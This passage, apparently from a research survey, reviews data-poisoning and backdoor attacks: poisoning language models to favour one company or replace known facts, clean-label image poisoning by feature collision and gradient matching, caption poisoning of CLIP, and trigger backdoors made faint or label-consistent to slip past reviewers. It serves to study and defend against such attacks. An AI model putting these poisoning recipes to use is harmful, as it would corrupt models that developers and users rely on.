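The number of poisoned examples needed varied just as widely in the attacks on the census data, which targeted 2,736 groups defined by attributes. For women in clerical jobs whose recorded relationship status was "unmarried", the attack needed poisoned examples equal to 2% of the clean data, or about 310. For those recorded as "not in family", it needed 7%, or about 1,100, although the two groups were similar in size and the clean model classified both perfectly. Groups often required fewer poisoned examples if many people with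 the same attributes had the opposite label. But even groups that matched in this respect differed widely, so an attacker would have trouble predicting the number from a description of the group.

These costs come from particular attacks, so a better attack might lower them. They also apply only to linear models, which cannot easily treat a group separately.

### How model size changes the damage

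*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studied the same question in neural networks, using 1,626 poisoning runs. The attacker flips the labels of examples already in the training set. The paper also uses $\alpha$ for the ratio of poisoned to clean examples in the group, so $\alpha = 2$ means flipping two thirds of the group's labels. The experiments used the census data, online comments that models sort into toxic and non-toxic, and photographs of celebrities.

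Poisoning damaged larger models more. At $\alpha=2$, average damage was higher for the largest model than for the smallest by 89% on the census data, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs. Most of the difference came from medium-sized groups. One consisted of 314 non-toxic comments annotated as Buddhist, out of 269,037 training comments. Flipping two thirds of their labels lowered accuracy on the group by 2 points for the smallest language model and by 82 points for a larger one. For the largest groups, model size made almost no difference.

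They argue that a larger model can memorise more and so learns separate behaviour for each group, while in a small model the neighbouring examples keep the boundary from moving. In terms of the inequality, a larger model has a smaller $\Delta$. Jagielski and colleagues had found the same pattern, with 61.6 points of damage in the large CIFAR-10 network and 32.7 in the small one.

The smallest groups hardly changed in any model, even at high poison ratios. Average damage was 4 points on the comments and 9 on the photographs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that below some size a model does not extend the flipped labels to the rest of the group. The explanation by group size therefore holds only above some minimum, and smaller groups may change little even when most of their examples are poisoned. The evidence for the middle range comes mainly from the comments, because the photographs included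 only nine groups.

### A group of 500 in a dataset of 100,000

In a training set of 100,000 examples, a group that makes up 0.5% has 500 examples. If the model gives the whole group whichever label most of the group's training examples have, an attacker can change that label by adding 501 mislabeled examples or by flipping 251 existing labels.

Jagielski and colleagues prove a version of this result for any learner that decides about each group from that group's labels alone. If the smallest group's share of the data is $q$, fewer than $2qn$ poisoned examples are enough to overturn its label more often than not, with probability at least $1 - e^{-qn/2}$ over the draw of the clean data. Here $qn = 500$, so the attacker needs fewer than 1,000 examples, with a negligible chance that this is not enough. The factor of two allows for samples that contain more of the group than expected. No algorithm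 of this kind can prevent the attack, because the data alone are not enough to determine which of the two labels is true.

The next table shows the same group as the dataset grows, assuming $\alpha=1$. For comparison, it also shows the amount of poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Clean dataset | Group size | Poison for the group | As a share of clean data | Poison at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
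| 100,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.5% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000, no new group members | 500 | 500 | 0.05% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000, group grows in proportion | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 30,000 |

The count stays constant only in the second row, where the developer collects more data about everything except the group. When a dataset grows by taking in more of the same stream, as a mail filter's does, the group usually grows with it, and the attacker needs a constant poisoning rate. His advantage over an indiscriminate attacker then stays at a factor of six as $n$ grows.

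The number of poisoned examples the attacker actually needs for this group could be quite different. In the large networks of Jagielski and colleagues, adding as many poisoned examples as the group had members did serious damage to well-chosen groups. For a group of 500, however, that is not many more than the 314 comments that had almost no effect on one model. If the developer used a linear classifier and the group were as hard to target as the "not in family" clerical workers, the attacker would need about 7,000 poisoned examples.

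### Shifting a preference about one subject

An attacker may target a language model's output on one subject, rather than for one group, to make it repeat a claim or show a preference. For example, he might want the model to favour one aircraft maker whenever a user compares two. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested such an attack on five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter.

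Graf and colleagues used three pairs of rival companies from an earlier pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues (2024): Boeing and Airbus, Citroën and Renault, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favour one side for varying reasons, then drew the poison from 40 and kept 20 for testing. The texts resemble comments on web pages, and they estimate that a small share of such comments would survive a developer's filtering. Poison made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens.

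The test compared the probability a model gave to a sentence favouring the attacker's side with the probability it gave to the same sentence with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference on average, and the clean models scored between 52% and 55%. The table gives the rise in this score, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. The last two columns show the rise that remained after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples.

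| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1%, after fine-tuning | Share retained at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Graf and colleagues describe the shift before fine-tuning as roughly stable across model sizes, particularly at higher poisoning rates. At 0.1% it stays between 18.6 and 20.7 points, but at 0.001% it nearly quadruples from the smallest model to the largest. One reason is that larger models had larger training corpora, so the same rate meant more poisoned tokens. At 0.001%, the smallest model's corpus of about 2.6 billion tokens contained 26,000 poisoned tokens, and the largest model's corpus of about 52 billion contained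 520,000. At 0.1% the shift seems to have reached a ceiling that hides this effect.

Their results can also be rearranged to compare models that saw about the same number of poisoned tokens.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 284,000 | 9.5 points (65 million parameters) | 11.1 points (709 million) |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | 16.0 points (150 million) | 11.2 points (1.3 billion) |
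| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 18.6 points (65 million) | 17.6 points (709 million) |

In the first and last rows, the larger corpus is eleven times the size of the smaller one, yet the shift is almost the same. In the middle row, nearly nine times as much clean text reduces the shift by less than a third. The shift therefore follows the number of poisoned examples much more closely than their share of the corpus.

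This fits poorly with the idea that the amount of poison needed grows with the amount of clean data about the subject. A corpus eleven times larger presumably contains about eleven times as much text about Boeing and Airbus, which should have made the same amount of poison much less effective. One possible reason it did not is that the clean text favors neither rival. The clean models had almost no preference between the two, so the poison had little to outweigh. Model size also changed along with the corpus, and if larger models learn more from each poisoned text, that could offset some of the dilution. With only three pairs of rivals and 20 test exchanges for each, small differences between models mean little.

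Clean fine-tuning removed more of the preference in larger models. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the share retained fell from about 40% to under 15% as model size increased. At 0.001%, the three smaller models retained 60% or more, and the two largest retained 14% and 21%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, shifts of 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning at the three rates, so a hundred times more poison made little lasting difference.

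The format of the poison mattered mostly after fine-tuning. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, plain text without question-and-answer labels shifted the base models by 17 to 20 points, about as much as chat transcripts did. In the largest model, fine-tuning then completely removed the effect of the plain text.

Plain claims have an advantage over backdoor triggers before training starts, because some developers use a language model to paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose. When Graf and colleagues did this to poisoned pages, the claim that one rival was better survived in 65% of them. In a separate test with backdoor poison, the trigger survived in 7%. Poison tied to a natural condition, such as a group or subject, has no odd string of characters for a paraphrase to drop.

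### Replacing a fact that the model already knows

Clean text rarely contradicts a planted preference between rival firms, but it often contradicts a false version of a well-known fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied facts such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued training them on new raw text, as developers do to keep a model up to date. The text covered 52 facts in styles ranging from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one, and the researchers varied the share of texts that gave the false version.

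With 10% false texts, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of responses. With 50% false texts they did so in 27% to 33%, and with 90% or more in over 55%. The abstract gives the last figure for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach it only at 90%. Roughly 30% of responses matched neither the true nor the false answer. Among the rest, the share of false answers was about a tenth when a tenth of the texts were false, and somewhat under half when half were. For these facts, the share of false answers followed the balance of true and false texts about the same fact.

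The true statements the models had seen in pretraining gave limited protection. When all the new text was false, answers began to change after about 1,000 training steps of four passages each, or roughly 80 passages per fact. Common facts shifted more than specialised ones, even though the models had presumably read the true versions of common facts far more often. Clean text seems to protect a fact better when it is in the current training run than when it was in an earlier one.

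The attack also damaged the model outside its subject. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply at every share of false text, and fell much less when the researchers trained on true versions alone. An attacker who poisoned a few facts within a large and varied corpus might do less of this damage, but this experiment cannot show that, because its training text contained only the 52 facts. It also cannot separate the effect of the number of false texts from the effect of their share, since more false texts always meant fewer true ones. Separating them would require fixing the number of false texts about a subject and varying only the number of true ones.

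## Forcing one wrong answer from an image classifier

A group of inputs may have hundreds of clean examples in the training set to counteract the poison. A single photograph has at most a few similar images there, so making the model misread it should take even less poison than attacking a group. An attacker who controls labels may need only one example, the photograph itself with the wrong label, because a network that can fit every training example will learn that label too. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) and *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) both mention this attack but rule it out, because they assume that other people check or assign the labels.

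Their attackers therefore have to make clean-label poison. This requires more poisoned examples than the narrow goal alone would, and most published poison counts for targeted attacks include both effects.

### Feature collision

An image network's second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those features. Developers with little data often use a form of transfer learning in which they take a network that someone else trained on a large collection of images, freeze every layer except the last, and train that layer on their own images.

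Write $\phi(x)$ for the features of an image $x$. The attacker of Shafahi and colleagues picks a target $x_t$, say a photograph of a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class that he wants the model to answer, say a dog. He then searches for a poisoned image:

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The first term pulls the poison's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance. People see a dog and label it as one. When the last layer trains on this image, its boundary has to move so that a point among the fish is classified as a dog. The real fish has almost the same features, so it is classified as a dog too.

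Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They added one poisoned image to 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish and retrained the last layer. The attack worked on all 1,099 targets they tried, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. They caution that attackers cannot generally expect every attack to work. Here, the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit the poisoned image and all the clean ones at once. The attacker needs to know the exact network, which is realistic when developers reuse public ones, but does not need to see the developer's data.

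A single poisoned image failed when training could change all the layers. The early layers learned to tell the poison from the target and moved the poison's features back among those of its own class, but left the target where it was. Training on the poison thus repaired the flaw in the features that feature collision exploits. The researchers overcame this by using 50 poisoned images made from different base images, with a faint copy of the target blended into each. About 60% of these attacks made a small CIFAR-10 network call a bird a dog. This was still easier than poisoning a network from the start of its training, because the network had already learned the clean images and trained on the poison for only ten more passes over the data.

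### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues begin with the shortcut that the clean-label condition forbids. A mislabeled copy of the target would influence training only through its gradient, so other images that produce a gradient in the same direction should have much the same effect. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target with the wrong label, and $g_p$ the average gradient of the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

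$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. To make a network classify one otter as a Labrador, the attacker changes the pixels in photographs of Labradors, each by at most $\epsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 255, until $\mathcal{B}$ is as low as he can get it. Training on these correctly labeled photographs then changes the model's parameters the way training on the otter labeled "Labrador" would. The gradients cover every layer of the network, whereas feature collision uses only the features near the end.

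To see how a small poison rate can be enough, let $g_c$ be the average gradient of the clean images. A training step moves the parameters against the mixed gradient $(1-p)g_c + p\,g_p$. If the step is small, it lowers the loss on the target with its wrong label when

$$(1-p)\,\langle g_t, g_c\rangle + p\,\langle g_t, g_p\rangle > 0$$

The poison has to outweigh only the part of the clean gradient that bears on the target, and most clean images presumably contribute little to that part. Geiping and colleagues measured how well the training gradient aligned with the attacker's gradient as a network trained. On clean data the alignment was positive at first and then turned negative, so ordinary training works against the wrong answer. With the poison included, it stayed positive throughout. They also prove that if the alignment stays above some fixed positive level and the steps are small enough,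 training settles at a point where small parameter changes can no longer lower the attacker's loss. The attacker aligns the gradients only at the parameters of a clean model he already has, but the measurements suggest that the alignment carries over to the other parameters the victim's model passes through during training.

The table compares the main results of the two papers. The third row comes from Geiping and colleagues, who replaced the objective in their own procedure with the feature-collision objective.

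| Method | What the developer trains | Training images | Poison count | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 1,800 dogs and fish from ImageNet | 1 (0.06%) | 100% |
| Feature collision | All layers of a pretrained small network | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 50 (0.1%) | about 60% |
| Feature collision | ResNet-18 from scratch | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 500 (1%) | 1.25% |
| Gradient matching | ResNet-18 from scratch | 50,000 (CIFAR-10) | 500 (1%) | 90% |
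| Gradient matching | ResNet-18 from scratch | 1.28 million (ImageNet) | about 640 (0.05%) | 80% |

Training from scratch raised the poison count from one image to hundreds and made feature collision almost useless. ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10, but the attack on it needed only slightly more poison. The two CIFAR-10 attacks on ResNet-18 allowed pixel changes of up to 16, and the ImageNet attack allowed changes of up to 8.

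Gradient matching also takes fairly little compute. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four hours on a graphics processor and required only a publicly available pretrained network. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier method that simulates some of the victim's training steps, would have taken more than 500 days.

Their attacker knows what type of network the developer uses but not its starting parameters. They also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model on uploaded images without revealing the model's design. With 0.1% of the training images poisoned and pixel values changed by up to 32, the attacker's label was the model's first choice in one of five runs and among its top five choices in all of them.

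### What happens when the set-up changes

Those success rates depend heavily on details of the victim's training. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, rebuilt the original experiments for several attacks and then changed one element at a time, running 100 trials for each result. Besides feature collision, they tested the convex polytope attack from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). Feature collision works reliably only when the attacker knows the victim's network, because different networks compute different features for the same image. The convex polytope attack tries to fix this by surrounding the target's features with those of several poisoned images, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. The last layer's boundary is flat, so if all the poisoned images lie on one side of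 it, the target must too.

| Change to the original set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Normalised and augmented training images | 42% | 37% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (already in use) |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Network type the attacker did not prepare for | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored left to right | 7% | 40% |

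The two columns use different set-ups. The feature collision attack used 50 poisoned images, and the developer kept training all layers of a small network. The convex polytope attack used five, and the developer trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 500 images.

Data augmentation, the standard practice of training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, also hinders gradient matching, but the attacker can prepare for it. In Geiping and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when only the developer used augmentation. It rose to 91% when the attacker also applied similar random changes while making the poison.

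Some attacks were described as clean-label even though they changed images too much to qualify. The original version of feature collision penalises large changes but still allows them, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show a cat that it distorted beyond recognition. When they limited the change to each pixel to 8 out of 255, which keeps the pictures looking natural, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to 7%.

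Geiping and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass his own suitcase. He has to prepare his poison from a picture of it, but the scanner will take a new one, perhaps from another angle. Merely mirroring the target image defeated most feature-collision attacks, which suggests that the attacker controls the answer for one image file rather than for one object. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not run this test on gradient matching.

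They then set up a common benchmark in which the attacker always prepares his poison on one known network, chooses targets at random and may change pixels by at most 8. He poisons 25 of 2,500 CIFAR-10 images when the developer trains only the last layer, and 500 of 50,000 when the developer trains from scratch. Bullseye polytope, listed in the table, is a later method that also surrounds the target.

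| Method | Last layer only, known network | Last layer only, other networks | From scratch, average of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The average for gradient matching combines a 45% success rate on ResNet-18, the network for which the attacker made the poison, with 25% and 8% on two other types of network. Geiping and colleagues raised their average on this benchmark to 41% by preparing the poison on all three types at once, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can partly compensate with more computation. The ranking was different on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Against networks trained from scratch, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials there and gradient matching in 32%,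 though with only 25 trials the difference could be chance.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also doubt that the poison rate is a good way to state a budget. They held it at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000, so the poison count rose from 5 to 500. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%. The effectiveness of a 1% poison rate therefore depended on both the method and the size of the training set. This experiment does not show how $m^*$ grows with $n$, because the poison count and the training set grew together.

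How hard the attack is also depends on the target. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, 70% of attacks succeeded on targets that the clean network classified with little confidence, compared with 53% on random targets of the same class. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* proposes measures of how hard each target is to poison, which a developer can calculate by training on clean data, without knowing anything about the attack. The attack is therefore easier than average for someone who can choose among many targets.

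### Poisoned images from a generator

An attacker who makes clean-label poison usually starts from randomly chosen photographs, although some make much better poison than others. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) generate better starting images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step they steer the model towards a picture of the right class and, much more weakly, towards a low value of the gradient-matching objective. They then apply ordinary gradient matching to the pictures and keep only the best ones.

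The table shows their results for training from scratch, with pixel changes of up to 16.

| Training set | Poison count | Gradient matching on random photographs | Gradient matching on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 (0.05%) | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 (0.1%) | 20% | 70% |
| ImageNet | 50 (0.004%) | 0% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 100 (0.008%) | 20% | 80% |

On ImageNet, an attack using 100 generated images succeeded 80% of the time. Geiping and colleagues reached the same rate with about 640 altered photographs, but their older attack made smaller pixel changes. When pixel changes were limited to 8 on the 0–255 scale, the generated images succeeded half the time.

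In these results, the number of poisoned images needed hardly depends on the size of the training set. This is good evidence that the attacker does not need to poison a fixed fraction of the data, but weaker evidence that clean data gives no protection. ImageNet has many more classes than CIFAR-10 and fewer images in each, about 1,300 compared with 5,000. If the clean images that counteract the poison are mainly those in the classes involved, the attacker had fewer of them to overcome on ImageNet, even though the dataset is larger. ImageNet images also have more pixels for the attacker to change.

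Class size also limits how many poisoned images an outsider can place. All the poison in these attacks belongs to one class, so 100 images are about 8% of that class on ImageNet. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the first 100 Google Images results for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest single source for each class supplied 5 to 14 of them. If a developer collects images this way, the attacker would need to be one of the largest sources for the poisoned class.

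Souri and colleagues averaged each result over only ten pairs of target and wrong label, so the percentages are rough. The attack also weakens under conditions like those in the benchmark. With 50 images on CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 10% of cases when pixel changes could not exceed 8. Even with 100 images, it succeeded in only 14% of cases against MobileNet-V2, a type of network the attacker had not prepared for. Success with 50 images fell from 70% to 40% when the developer used mixup, a form of augmentation that trains on blends of pairs of images.

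The attack needs few poisoned images, but the attacker must know a lot about the victim's training data. He needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the victim's, and in these experiments training that model took all or most of the training set. Someone who can only place a few pictures on the web would rarely have that much data, though he could if the dataset were public. Human annotators classified the generated images correctly 96.8% of the time and real photographs 93% of the time. This supports the claim that the generated images carry correct labels, but the annotators saw them before the final pixel changes.

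*SAGE*, from October 2026, still uses three methods from 2018 to 2020 as its representative clean-label targeted attacks: feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching.

### When nobody checks the labels

It is easiest to see how much of this cost comes from making the poison look innocent in models where the attacker can write false labels freely. Image-text models such as CLIP train on pictures from the web and their captions. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the caption. Contrastive training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest. The caption serves as the label, and the person who posts the picture writes it. No human reviews it before training.

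In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models trained on image-caption pairs by adding pairs that matched the target image with captions naming the wrong thing. Three false pairs among 3 million gave a 40% chance that the model would assign the target to the attacker's chosen class out of 1,000 classes. The attack requires no optimisation and no knowledge of the network. It can fail if training fits a false pair by changing the model's representation of the caption instead of the image. Using several different captions for the same image makes this less likely, because a single change to the image's representation then fits all the pairs.

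Forcing one wrong answer with false captions took a few examples in a dataset of millions. Clean-label attacks on networks trained from scratch needed 50 to 100 images with a generator, and several hundred without one, to succeed in most cases. The comparison is loose because the models, datasets and success rates differ, but clean-label poison also requires computation and some knowledge of the victim's network, while false captions require neither. Carlini and Terzis make a similar comparison with semi-supervised learning, in which most training images have no labels for the attacker to falsify. An earlier attack there needed a poison rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 times the rate needed with false captions.

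An attack that needs only a few false pairs in one dataset may need more in a larger one. Carlini and Terzis also inserted 15 false pairs among 15 million, and the attack succeeded 20% of the time. That was five times as many false pairs as in the smaller dataset, at the same rate of one in a million, but the attack succeeded half as often. If only the count mattered, 15 pairs should have done better than three. The two datasets differ in content as well as size, and with 32 models behind each figure, the difference could also be partly chance. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison.

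They also planted a backdoor triggered by a small patch on the image. It took 300 poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.01%) to reach an attack success rate of about 50%. That is 100 times the number of pairs that gave 40% success on a single target image. The single-target attack only has to make the model memorise one picture, whereas a backdoor must work on pictures the model has never seen.

Carlini and Terzis shrank the training set and measured how similarly the model represented two unrelated pictures once both carried the patch. This similarity predicts attack success. With 300 poisoned pairs, it was almost the same for every training set size between 50,000 and 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. Larger models were easier to attack. One with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned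 it every time. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) lists later attacks that build on this work, including some that optimise the trigger and others that target federated learning.

With 75 poisoned pairs, the effect held up to a million images but weakened at two and three million. A count that works on smaller datasets can therefore be too small for larger ones, although 300 pairs were enough at every size tested.

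## Planting a visual trigger in an image classifier

Clean data protects a model from most kinds of poisoning because it contains examples that contradict the poison. It rarely contradicts a backdoor, since hardly any clean images contain the trigger. A few dozen mislabeled images have been enough to plant a backdoor in ordinary image classifiers. Attackers usually need more poisoned images if they want a trigger that reviewers will not notice, or labels that look correct.

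### The attacker who trains the model

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors to neural network research. The attacker is a company that a developer pays to train a model. The developer tests the model on his own images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The company can use as much poisoned data as it likes and can also change the training settings, which Gu and colleagues sometimes had to do before training would converge.

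The BadNets experiments began with MNIST. The researchers copied some of the training images, brightened one or a few pixels in a corner that is always dark in clean images, and gave the copies a wrong label. In one set of experiments, the trigger turned one chosen digit into another, and they trained a model for each of the 90 possible pairs. Every model gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of triggered test images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another experiment, the trigger made the model answer with the next digit up, which worked on over 99% of images. To do this, the model had to recognise the digit as well as the trigger.

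They then attacked a detector for US traffic signs, trained on 8,612 images, with a trigger the size of a small sticker. They tested three stickers, with a separate model for each, and every model read over 90% of stop signs bearing its sticker as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.2%, 89.3% and 87.1% for the three models, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the attack. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to between 76.3% and 84.7%, so a developer who checked each class separately might have noticed.

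The backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained the model's last layers on clean Swedish signs, as another developer reusing the model might. The new model scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. A model built the same way from the clean network lost only 2.5 percentage points on triggered images.

Gu and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount of poison needed. They noted that the MNIST attack succeeded even when backdoored images made up "only 10%" of the training set, which would be thousands of images. An attacker who does the training himself can add that many without difficulty.

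### Fifty photographs among 600,000

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu et al., 2017) assumes a much less powerful attacker. He knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few labeled photographs, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. He wants a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people to identify him as one of them. An identification counts only if the system's confidence is at least 85%.

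The version that needed the fewest poisoned examples used a single photograph as the key. Chen and colleagues added five slightly noisy copies of one person's picture to the training data, labeled with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the system gave the wrong name to the original picture and every new noisy copy. This is close to a targeted attack, because the key is one image.

A trigger that anyone can wear took about ten times as many pictures. Chen and colleagues edited an accessory onto photographs of various people and labeled them all with the target's name. With a medium-sized accessory, 57 of these photographs raised the attack success rate to around 90%, while clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the usual 97.8%. The gap between targeting a single picture and planting a general trigger was larger in contrastive models.

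Chen and colleagues also tried the attack with real accessories, photographing five volunteers from five angles. For each volunteer tested, the poison combined 20 camera photographs of the other four with edited pictures. With one of the accessories, two volunteers fooled the system in every photograph after 40 poisoned examples. The other three did not do so even after 200. An edited trigger looks the same in every image, but a worn one changes with the face and the camera angle, which probably explains much of the difference.

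The poison rate in these experiments depends on the denominator. The 57 poisoned photographs are about 0.01% of the whole dataset. However, the developer balanced the data by drawing 90 pictures of each person in every pass, or 115,470 in total, and 57 is 0.05% of that. The average person had fewer than 500 pictures, so 57 false ones would make up about a tenth of the photographs under the target's name. Someone inspecting that folder would be much more likely to find them than the overall rate suggests.

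### Paying for a fainter trigger

People who review the training data may notice a conspicuous trigger, so Chen and colleagues blended a pattern of random noise over the whole photograph at low opacity. The attacker can choose a different opacity when using the backdoor later, because by then the reviewers are no longer looking. The table gives the attack success rate for two opacities in the poisoned photographs and two in the photographs used to trigger the backdoor.

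| Poisoned photographs | 10% in training, 50% in use | 20% in training, 50% in use | 10% in training, 20% in use | 20% in training, 20% in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 69% | 97% | 38% | 54% |
| 230 | 97% | 99.9% | 54% | 75% |
| 577 | 99.9% | 99.97% | 86% | 75% |
| 1,154 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 93% |

When the attacker used the trigger at 50% opacity, halving its strength in the training photographs doubled the number of poisoned photographs he needed for a 97% success rate, from 115 to 230. With 577 photographs, the difference disappeared. In the last two columns, where the trigger was also faint in use, the fainter training version did worse with few photographs and better with many. An attacker therefore tends to need fewer poisoned photographs with a stronger trigger, as theory also predicts, but these results do not give a fixed ratio between trigger strength and the number of photographs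 needed.

The trigger's area also mattered. Chen and colleagues reduced two accessories to 20% opacity in the training photographs, then showed them at full opacity when attacking the trained classifier. The accessory covering more of the face around the eyes needed 57 poisoned photographs for a success rate above 90%. With the same number, a thinner one reached only 7%, even at its largest size, and it needed roughly ten times as many to catch up. All the accessories they tried passed 90% with 577.

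The victim's network can raise or lower the number of poisoned photographs an attack needs. Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on a network that another team had already trained on clean faces, with the developer training only the last layer. The medium-sized accessory needed 230 photographs to exceed 90% success, a cartoon pattern blended over the picture needed 1,154, and the noise pattern needed only 11. When the earlier layers are frozen, the attack depends on whether they respond strongly to the trigger, which an attacker who doesn't know the network cannot easily predict.

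### Paying for correct labels

In all these attacks, the poisoned images carried wrong labels. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that this makes them easy to detect. They mixed 100 poisoned images into the 50,000 of CIFAR-10, then trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on each training image. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, and their labels were obviously wrong to a person looking at them.

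The attack mostly fails if the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. For example, to make a model classify any image with the trigger as a bird, the attacker would add the trigger to pictures of real birds. The model can recognise these birds by their shape and colour, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

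Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise. One method changed the pixels slightly, in the direction that most increased a separate network's error. The other used an image generator to move each picture a little towards another class. They kept the changes small enough that every image they inspected still matched its label. The trigger then became the easiest way for the model to get the right answer. During training, the model's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and stayed high without it, which supports this explanation.

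The table shows what correct labels cost on CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned images | Count | Share of the training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, visible trigger | 75 | 0.15% | High success |
| Correct labels, otherwise unaltered | 1,250 | 2.5% | Over 50% success for one target class in ten |
| Correct labels, harder to recognise | 75 | 0.15% | Over 50% success for half the target classes |
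| Correct labels, harder to recognise, faint trigger | 300 | 0.6% | Successful overall when the attacker uses a fully visible trigger |

Without the alterations, more than sixteen times as many images produced a much weaker attack. With them, the attack needed about as many images as the mislabeled attack, although at 75 images the backdoor was still unreliable. The attacker also needs computing power and knowledge, since he must have data like the developer's and a network to craft the images against. When Turner and colleagues gave him only a different dataset and a different type of network, the attack was weaker but still much more effective than one using unaltered images.

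An attacker who kept the labels correct again needed more poisoned images when the trigger was faint. Turner and colleagues tested triggers at a quarter of full strength or less, and none worked with 75 poisoned images, but all worked with 300. As in the face experiments, the attacker could raise the trigger's strength after training. Whenever a faint trigger worked on more than 20% of images, a fully visible version worked on nearly all of them.

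Standard augmentation almost completely disabled Turner and colleagues' original trigger, because cropping can cut it off. A version designed to survive cropping and mirroring worked better with augmentation than without it. They suggest that augmentation makes the whole task harder and so leads the model to rely more on the trigger. Adding poison is also useful only up to a point. When they marked all 5,000 images of the target class, the model relied completely on the trigger and could no longer recognise that class without it.

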